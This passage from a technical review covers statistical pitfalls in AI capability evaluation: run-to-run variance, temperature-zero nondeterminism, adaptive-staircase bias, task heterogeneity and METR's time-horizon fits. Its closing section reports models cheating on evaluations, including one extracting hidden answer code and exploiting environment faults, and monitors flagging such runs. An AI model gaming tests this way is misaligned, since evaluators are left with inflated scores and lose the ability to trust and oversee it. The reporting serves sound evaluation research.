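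Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied a single task in more depth. Six pairings of agent and model each made 52 attempts to improve a program that predicts flight delays. The standard deviation between runs of one pairing was typically 0.0107 on the accuracy scale, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When they compared two pairings using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. If an evaluator set a pass mark midway between the best and worst averages, the same pairing would sometimes pass and sometimes fail.

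Some of the variation can come from the grader. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points for two agents over three complete reruns. When a language model regraded fixed sets of recorded attempts three times, the scores varied by 0.95 and 0.79 points. For the second agent, regrading alone produced more variation than complete reruns, so three repetitions are probably too few to separate the grader's variation from the agent's.

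### Temperature zero

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, a word or part of a word. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable token, so its answers to the same prompt should be identical. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab requested 1,000 answers to one prompt at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

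The answers differed because the server processed each request in a batch with other people's requests. The size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. With software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, an improved version of this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), these rounding differences hardly affect token probabilities close to 0 or 1 but can noticeably change those between 0.2 and 0.8. A small change early in a long answer can then change the rest of it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that this problem is worst in reasoning models. Bjarnason and colleagues also saw agents' attempts diverge early, often within the first few percent of tokens. Even at temperature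 zero, single-run scores of Qwen3-32B still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%.

Setting the temperature to zero can also change the success curve. With one agent program, DeepSWE-preview's average score fell from 31.4% at temperature 1 to 20.4% at temperature 0. Evaluators should therefore test at the temperature people will use.

Even when the average stays the same, a low temperature can turn variation within tasks into variation between them. *GYROval* (2026) cites the statistician Evan Miller's warning about this, with a true-or-false example in which the variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4. Those figures fit a model whose chances of answering correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the evaluator averages many attempts at each question, only the between-task variance of 1/12 remains. At temperature zero, every chance becomes 0 or 1, the between-task variance is 1/4, and repeated attempts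 no longer reduce the variance. Wang found a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the variation was within tasks at temperature 0.8 and between tasks at 0.2, while the total was about the same.

### Fresh tasks and reused tasks

A staircase can be used even with a model that always gives the same answer to the same task. Suppose such a model can solve 30% of the tasks at level 4. If the evaluator draws a new task at random from a large pool for every trial, the model has a 30% chance of success on each level 4 trial, regardless of earlier results. Its results follow the same probabilities as those of a model with a 30% chance of solving each level 4 task.

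The theory of staircases therefore applies here too, including the slope bias. In the earlier four-trial example, the average observed rate at level 4 would still be 0.269 instead of 0.3. The evaluator estimates the success curve averaged over all tasks at each rating.

This argument fails if she reuses tasks. In the extreme case, each level has only one task and the model always repeats its answers. Once the staircase reaches a task the model passes next to a harder one it fails, it alternates between them for the rest of the test. After 30 trials, the model's success rate is 100% at one level and 0% at the next, so the fitted slope is infinite. If the tasks are drawn at random from the five-level example, with success rates of 0.9 to 0.1, the apparent threshold will be at least 1.5 levels from the true one in 30% of such tests, however long they run.

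Small task banks cause a milder problem even when no task is reused. If a level has ten tasks and the model can solve three of them, its chance of solving the next task falls from 30% to 22% after one success, because only two of the remaining nine are solvable.

Kaernbach's double-trial method also requires the second trial at each level to use a different task of the same rating. If both trials use the same task and the model repeats its answer, the recorded answer always matches the one that moved the track, so the method no longer protects against the bias.

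Repeating a whole adaptive test may not average out the tasks' peculiarities, because a test that always picks the most informative task will tend to pick the same ones again. Su and Choe (2025), in *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing*, found that choosing items partly at random spread use across the whole item bank with negligible loss of accuracy.

These conclusions about staircases follow from probability theory, and none of the language model studies described here ran a staircase. The medical test by Zheng and colleagues uses each question at most once, so it avoids reuse but cannot separate the two kinds of chance. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) models repeated answers, but in its simulations the five answers to each item are independent and the item's ratings fully determine the probability of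 success. The simulations therefore leave out differences between items with the same ratings.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) come closer to a direct test in *Psychometric-Based Evaluation for Theorem Proving with Large Language Models*. They ran an adaptive test on ten models that write mathematical proofs. Each round selected five theorems, and the model attempted each one 128 times. A theorem could be selected again after ten rounds, with the same peculiarities as before.

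The test ends when the ability score has changed by less than 0.01 in each of ten consecutive rounds. With the published settings, however, a round of five theorems can change the score by at most 0.02, even if every prediction is as wrong as possible. Ten small changes in a row may therefore result from the small step size, and do not show that the score has reached the model's true ability.

### Why the average curve is flatter

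When tasks with the same rating differ in difficulty, the average success curve is flatter than the curve for any one of them. Suppose each task has a logistic curve with a slope of 1, and the tasks' true difficulties scatter around their rating with a standard deviation of 2 levels. With a slope of 1, that is also 2 on the logit scale, the scale of log-odds. The average curve is then close to a logistic curve with slope

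b / √(1 + 0.346 · s²)

where b is the slope within each task and s is the standard deviation between tasks on the logit scale. For b = 1 and s = 2 this gives 0.65. The approximation is slightly off in the middle, where the exact slope is 0.61.

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate on a task of typical difficulty | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Average success rate over all tasks | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

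A few unusually easy tasks raise the average at level 5, and a few unusually hard ones lower it at level 1, which flattens the curve. Random differences between subjects flatten a pooled curve in the same way.

The 50% threshold is level 3 on both curves, but the 80% thresholds are levels 1.61 and about 0.78. If task length doubles with each level, the two 80% thresholds differ by a factor of 1.8 in length. Both are correct, because the first applies to a task of typical difficulty for its rating and the second to a task drawn at random.

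Flattening lowers the slope of the curve being measured, whereas adaptive selection biases the estimate of that slope upward, so the two effects can hide each other. On an average curve with a slope of 0.65, steps of one level are about as large, relative to the spread, as the larger steps in Kaernbach's simulations. The median bias he found after 30 trials, 39%, would raise the estimate from 0.65 to 0.90. Because 0.90 is close to the within-task slope of 1, the evaluator might conclude that her tasks are nearly uniform and that the staircase has measured the slope well. With more fresh tasks, the estimate would fall towards 0.65.

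### What repeated runs can identify

A pooled curve with a slope of 0.65 could come from the tasks just described, or from uniform tasks that all have a slope of 0.65. Tasks that the model always passes or always fails could also produce a closely matching curve, if their difficulties scatter widely enough. Distinguishing these cases requires a second attempt at each task. At the threshold, both attempts succeed 25% of the time for uniform tasks, 35% for the tasks in the example and 50% for all-or-nothing tasks.

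If every task has the same slope and the scatter is the same at every level, the evaluator can calculate the slope within tasks:

b = (fall in the average success rate per level) / (chance that one attempt succeeds − chance that two both succeed)

In the example, the numerator is 0.151, the drop in average success rate per level at the threshold. The denominator is 0.5 − 0.349, also 0.151, so b is 1. If she estimates the numerator from a short staircase, the bias in that slope estimate carries over into b.

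Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, makes a similar argument about task length. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, plots success against the time a skilled human needs for each task. Some analysts had inferred from the shape of such curves that an agent's hazard, its risk of failing in the next minute, declines as a task goes on. Zhao shows that the curves cannot support this. In his model, the success probability on a task of length t is

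p = e^(−z · (t/c)^k)

where c is a constant and z is a difficulty factor that varies between tasks but does not depend on their length. The hazard is constant if k is 1, rises during the task if k is above 1, and falls if k is below 1. Averaging over tasks hides k, because the easier ones make up more and more of the successes as length increases. The pooled hazard can then decline even if it rises within every task.

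Two independent attempts both succeed with probability p², which doubles the exponent. This equals the chance of succeeding once on a task 2^(1/k) times as long, so the curve for double successes is the ordinary curve shifted by 1/k doublings of task length. The table uses one of Zhao's examples, a pooled curve that all three values of k can produce, at the task length where single attempts succeed half the time.

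| k | Hazard within a task | One attempt succeeds | Both attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Falls | 50% | 33% |
| 1 | Constant | 50% | 36% |
| 2 | Rises | 50% | 43% |

Zhao applied this to METR's published results, which include repeated runs. For the five most capable models in the first data release, the estimates of 1/k ranged from 0.24 to 0.43, and every 95% interval was entirely below 1, which suggests a rising hazard. The evidence from the second release is weaker, with intervals entirely below 1 for three of five models. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with human attempts, none of the ten models had an interval entirely below 1.

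The estimates assume that attempts at a given task are independent of each other. If attempts launched together share a server fault, they succeed or fail together more often, and the estimate of k is too high. Zhao therefore paired runs from different batches to get these estimates for the first release and the three-out-of-five figure for the second. This removes the effect of faults confined to one batch, but not of faults that persist across batches.

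Even a reliable estimate of k above 1 would have two possible explanations. Errors might compound during a task, or tasks that take humans longer might be disproportionately harder for agents from the start. Researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths to distinguish between them.

The same data are strong evidence that tasks differ. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. He also cites Moss, who found that using a typical task instead of an average over tasks changes the 80% threshold by about a factor of ten.

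### Many tasks or many attempts

With a fixed number of attempts and enough tasks, an evaluator who wants one model's average success rate should use each task once. If she runs r attempts at each task, n in total, the variance of the observed rate is

(r · variance between tasks + variance within tasks) / n

The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, for 30 attempts at the threshold.

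| Design | Uniform tasks | Tasks in the example | All-or-nothing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tasks, 1 attempt each | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 10 tasks, 3 attempts each | 9.1 | 12.2 | 15.8 |
| 3 tasks, 10 attempts each | 9.1 | 19.5 | 28.9 |

Repeats make more sense when tasks are expensive to write or set up. The best number of attempts per task is the square root of

(cost of a new task / cost of an attempt) × (variance within tasks / variance between tasks)

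In the example, the second ratio is 1.5, so if a new task uses as much of her budget as ten attempts, she should run about four attempts at each task.

Repeated attempts also help when an evaluator compares two models on the same tasks, because much of the variation between tasks then cancels out. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, a difference must reach 11 points to be statistically significant if the evaluator ignores that both models attempted the same problems. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging repeated attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4. Two staircases usually select different tasks, which loses much of this advantage. The evaluator can recover some of it by fixing the order of tasks within each level in advance, so that both models get the same tasks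 whenever their staircases reach the same level.

An evaluator with 30 attempts might use 20 for a staircase with fresh tasks and the other ten to repeat ten of those tasks, to measure how much the model's results vary on the same task. Ten pairs are too few to give a useful estimate for one model. In the example, two attempts at the same task disagree on 30% of tasks, and the standard error of that figure would be 14 points. The evaluator would have to combine pairs from many tests.

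She also has to choose, without looking at the results, which tasks to repeat. Zhao calculated that when the true value of 1/k was 1, favouring harder tasks gave an estimate of 1.14, and favouring easier ones gave 1.73.

### Formatting failures and refusals

Models sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to a task's difficulty, such as returning an answer in the wrong format. An evaluator can treat these failures as lapses if they are equally common at every difficulty level. In the first of Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's three experiments, 13 of 116 runs got no score, including three that delivered no program. In the two later experiments, none of 312 runs and four of 156 got no score.

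Suppose 11% of attempts at every level of the example curve fail because the answer is malformed. Then the success rate can't exceed 89%, the 50% threshold falls from level 3 to level 2.75, and the 80% threshold falls from 1.61 to 0.82. Those are the right thresholds for someone who has to rely on the model as it is. To measure ability without these lapses, the evaluator can rerun malformed attempts before choosing the next level, if a malformed answer is equally likely whether or not the model would otherwise have solved the task. An agent that runs out of time on hard tasks doesn't meet that condition, so its timeouts should count as failures.

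The lapse rate can be checked directly with very easy tasks outside the staircase, but many are needed for a precise estimate. Twenty successes in a row are still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a lapse rate of up to 14%.

Refusals can behave differently from lapses. A model that refuses a task because of its subject will probably refuse it again, so the failure is due to the task rather than chance. In a staircase with fresh tasks, refusing 5% of the tasks at every level is indistinguishable from a lapse rate of 5%. But if the bank has only one task at level 2 and the model refuses it every time, a track that starts below that level never gets past it. Rerunning the task does not help, but if the model keeps refusing, the evaluator knows she needs to replace the task or score it separately.

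## Time horizons and other thresholds for frontier models, 2025 to 2026

METR's time horizon is a 50% threshold measured in human working time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) calls the chart that tracks it the most famous in AI. METR doesn't use a staircase, so its fitted slopes don't have the staircase bias. But if a slope is wrong for some other reason, using it to convert the 50% horizon to a horizon at another success rate will still introduce an error.

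### METR's procedure

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. One eight-hour task is to achieve a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies.

METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and timed them on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has no usable human times, it estimates the length.

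Each model then attempts every task about eight times, using a program that lets it run code and other tools. METR scores each attempt as a success or a failure and fits a logistic curve by maximum likelihood. Each level of difficulty stands for a doubling of task length. Tasks from a large family of similar tasks count for less, in proportion to one over the square root of the family's size. With h as the 50% horizon and b as the slope per doubling, the earlier conversion formula gives the horizon for any other success rate q:

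t(q) = h · 2^(ln((1 − q)/q)/b)

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.54 and 0.69.

METR estimates the uncertainty by randomly resampling task families, tasks and attempts from its data many times and refitting the curve each time. The resulting intervals are wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon was 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729 minutes. Much of this uncertainty comes from differences between tasks of the same length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks close to its horizon and always failed another third.

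All the models attempt the same tasks, so an unusually easy or hard set shifts all their horizons in the same direction. Kwa and colleagues therefore trusted the growth trend more than any single model's horizon.

Fixing the task suite before running the model avoids staircase dependence. The model attempts every task the same number of times regardless of its results, so the covariance between success rate and number of trials is zero. The fitted slope can still have the smaller bias that affects any small sample.

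### Where earlier results can affect the test

Dependence on earlier results could return if METR ran extra attempts on tasks near a model's apparent threshold. Suppose a model attempts each task six times, and METR adds six more attempts if the model passes two, three or four times. On tasks with a true success rate of 80%, the average observed rate would be 83%, because the extra attempts would tend to raise low early rates but would not be run after high ones. On tasks with a true rate of 20%, the average would be 17%. METR fits its curve to the success rate on each task, so the curve would be about 15% too steep.

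METR's published procedure now launches six independent runs for every task, about 1,000 in all, rather than choosing tasks adaptively. The numbers vary slightly because some runs crash. METR also chooses and adjusts the agent program on a separate set of development tasks before the main test.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks to its task suite, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks at least eight hours long rose from 14 to 31. METR wanted more long tasks because models were improving quickly, so the performance of earlier models influenced the range of task lengths. That alone does not bias a new model's success rates, since the new model's answers played no part in choosing the tasks.

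Choosing tasks because earlier models failed them would be more harmful. Kwa and colleagues criticised other benchmarks for doing this because it makes models look weaker relative to humans. METR gives different reasons for its changes. The new tasks came from an existing collection and had since passed quality checks. Most of the removed or revised tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that models could exploit. METR probably found some of these faults by reading models' attempts, so the changes probably depended partly on the results.

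The new suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered one GPT-4 version's by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR attributed the new trend to a slightly different mix of task difficulty and acknowledged that it had no "rigid selection criteria". Random variation and new testing software also contributed to the changes in individual horizons. When METR ran the original tasks on both the old and new software, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes and o3's fell from 94 to 78.

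In its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR also measured how removing tasks after seeing a model fail them affects the time horizon. It reviewed failed runs by an earlier version of the model and found seven tasks that seemed broken or unfair. Removing them raised the horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this "a highly biased procedure" because it had looked for faults only in failed runs, and it kept the lower figure as its main result.

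The bias arises even if every removed task is broken. Suppose a model truly solves 50 of 100 tasks, but faulty scoring fails five of its correct solutions and passes five incorrect ones. The observed success rate is still 50%. If the evaluator checks only the failures and drops the five faulty tasks, the rate rises to 50 out of 95, or 53%. If she checks every task and drops all ten faulty ones, it stays at 50%.

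Task repairs during an evaluation could have the same effect. METR says it sometimes has to fix tasks and restart runs. If its staff look for faults mainly after surprising failures, the repairs will tend to raise the model's score.

### What a slope error does to other horizons

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 320 minutes and a true slope of 0.6 per doubling, but the evaluator estimates the slope as 0.72, which is 20% too steep.

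| Success rate | Horizon with the true slope | Horizon with the steeper slope | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 65 minutes | 84 minutes | +31% |
| 50% | 320 minutes | 320 minutes | None |
| 20% | 26 hours | 20 hours | −23% |
| 10% | 68 hours | 44 hours | −35% |

The evaluator overstates what the model can do reliably and understates what it can do occasionally. A staircase could produce an error of this size. In Kaernbach's simulations with the smaller step, the median slope was still 20% too steep after 100 trials. On this curve, that step corresponds to making each task about 1.5 times as long as the one before.

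The 10% horizon matters when even rare success would be dangerous, for example if an attacker can let a model try repeatedly. With a 10% chance on each attempt, ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success. The real figure is probably lower, because models tend to pass or fail the same task consistently. Even so, an evaluator who thinks the 10% horizon is 44 hours will underestimate the length of the tasks the attacker could complete.

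METR used a similar conversion when it assessed the risk from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It projected that OpenAI's models would have a 50% horizon below 20 hours for the next six months, and expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter as long, or under 5 hours. The model's 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes and its 80% horizon was about 30 minutes, a ratio of 5.4. Applying that ratio to 20 hours gives an 80% horizon of 3.7 hours, so METR's assumption was somewhat cautious.

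### Fits that are too shallow

The slope errors METR has found in its own fits are in the opposite direction. Until March 2026, its software penalized the likelihood by an amount that grew with the square of the slope, which made every curve slightly too shallow. In an analysis that month, METR (2026) reported that removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons.

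Unlike on a staircase, an error in the fitted slope can change the 50% horizon of the strongest models, because they pass most of the suite. Most of the evidence comes from tasks well below their threshold, and a shallower curve through those results reaches 50% at a longer task length.

METR also estimated how other errors affect recent models. The table shows how the horizons would change if it corrected them.

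| Source of error | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on steep slopes | Down by up to 20% | Generally up |
| Shape of the curve | Down by up to 35% | Up by up to 100% |
| Inaccurate task lengths | Down by about 30%, possibly 0% to 60% | Up by about 20%, possibly 0% to 50% |

The shape of the curve matters because models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which makes the fitted curve too shallow, as in Wichmann and Hill's example of the observer who blinked. METR tested this by changing every result for Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although this made the model's record strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

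One remedy is to fit a single slope to all the models. For Opus 4.6, the published figures imply a slope of about 0.41 per doubling when METR fits the model separately and 0.58 when all the models share a slope. Sharing the slope lowers the 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 8 hours 20 minutes and raises the 80% horizon from about 70 minutes to 96. The change in slope is about twice the hypothetical error of 20%.

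The two fits differ more at low success rates, with 10% horizons of roughly 480 hours using the separate slope and 115 hours using the shared one. The longest task in the suite takes 30 hours, so METR's data cannot show which estimate is more accurate.

The shared slope predicted results on unseen task families better than any of METR's alternatives. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) confirmed this in October with data on 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The shared slope beat separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures of prediction. This suggests much of the apparent difference in slope between models is noise. However, the advantage is an average over many models, and a model that really is unusually consistent or erratic will get the wrong 80% horizon.

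### Errors in task length

METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length. The factor is four for tasks that had no usable human time, whose lengths researchers estimated. These errors flatten the success curve, as do other differences between tasks with the same assigned length. The longest assigned lengths are also more likely to be overestimates, which raises the measured horizons of the strongest models.

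To estimate the effect, METR added more random error to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to lengths with no error. The correction lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised its 80% horizon by 9%. The extrapolation is very uncertain, because adding about as much error as the data already contain sometimes left the 50% horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

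The task lengths also depend on which human attempts METR counts. In the original study, only 286 of the 558 attempts at the two sets of longer tasks succeeded, and METR used only the times from those. People who failed might have needed much longer, so the average successful time probably understates a task's length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a November post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

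Time horizons also depend on whom METR times. On a small set of changes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. METR's timed workers, like the contractors, have little prior knowledge of the project they work on.

Human completion times would be an uneven scale of difficulty for AI even if they were measured perfectly. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve shared by all the models. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes but rose almost linearly elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

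The flat region can greatly change an 80% horizon. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. Under METR's formula, its 80% horizon is 12 minutes. If difficulty did not change between 2 and 30 minutes, the model's success rate would be 65% throughout that range, and its 80% horizon would be only 48 seconds.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on held-out task families, and on average the curves beat the shared-slope fit on every measure they displayed. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the estimates for some of these models moved outside METR's original confidence intervals. For the strongest models, all the fits nearly coincide, so the flat region has little effect on current frontier estimates.

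Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability on a scale that does not depend on human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the pair's own time horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of relative ability even where its conversion into minutes is wrong.

### Tasks longer than the suite contains

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours from its Time Horizon 1.1 suite are unreliable. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. When a model passes many of the longest tasks, the suite provides little evidence of the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50%.

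Lee points out that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so its apparent jump beyond the earlier trend could be a statistical artefact. When METR excluded tasks with public descriptions and solutions, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of five research engineering tasks on which it had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR considered the scores legitimate.

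Adding more long tasks helps reduce the uncertainty. With the January suite, the upper limit of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But the new tasks have to be hard enough for the models to fail some of them, and the suite needs accurate human completion times to place those failures on the scale.

A fitted formula always gives a horizon for a model that improves beyond the suite, but that horizon depends on the formula's assumed shape. METR tried a local regression that assumes no overall formula. After METR added errors to the task lengths, some of these fits never fell to 50%, so they gave no horizon for Opus 4.6. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the relation between human time and difficulty to continue unchanged beyond 30 hours. Difficulty could rise steeply beyond that point or have another flat region, and a good logistic fit to shorter tasks would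 not reveal either.

In November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that would take humans far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Longer tasks should help place the upper part of the curve, but their lengths are estimates, and people have to use judgement to score open-ended work.

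### Cheating

How METR scores cheating can affect a time horizon estimate far more than a 20% error in the slope. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its standard agent program. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

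| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is reasonable for someone who needs honest work from the model, but it understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do.

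Discarding attempts in which a model cheated makes the model look too capable if it cheats mainly when it cannot solve a task honestly. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding these attempts also left several of the most informative long tasks with no data, which helps explain the very wide interval.

A few cheating attempts can change a model's measured time horizon. In the evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a monitoring model flagged 27 of 385 runs, and reviewers confirmed that 14 involved cheating. Counting those 14 as failures reduced the horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes.

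METR did not consider any of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this conclusion on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.
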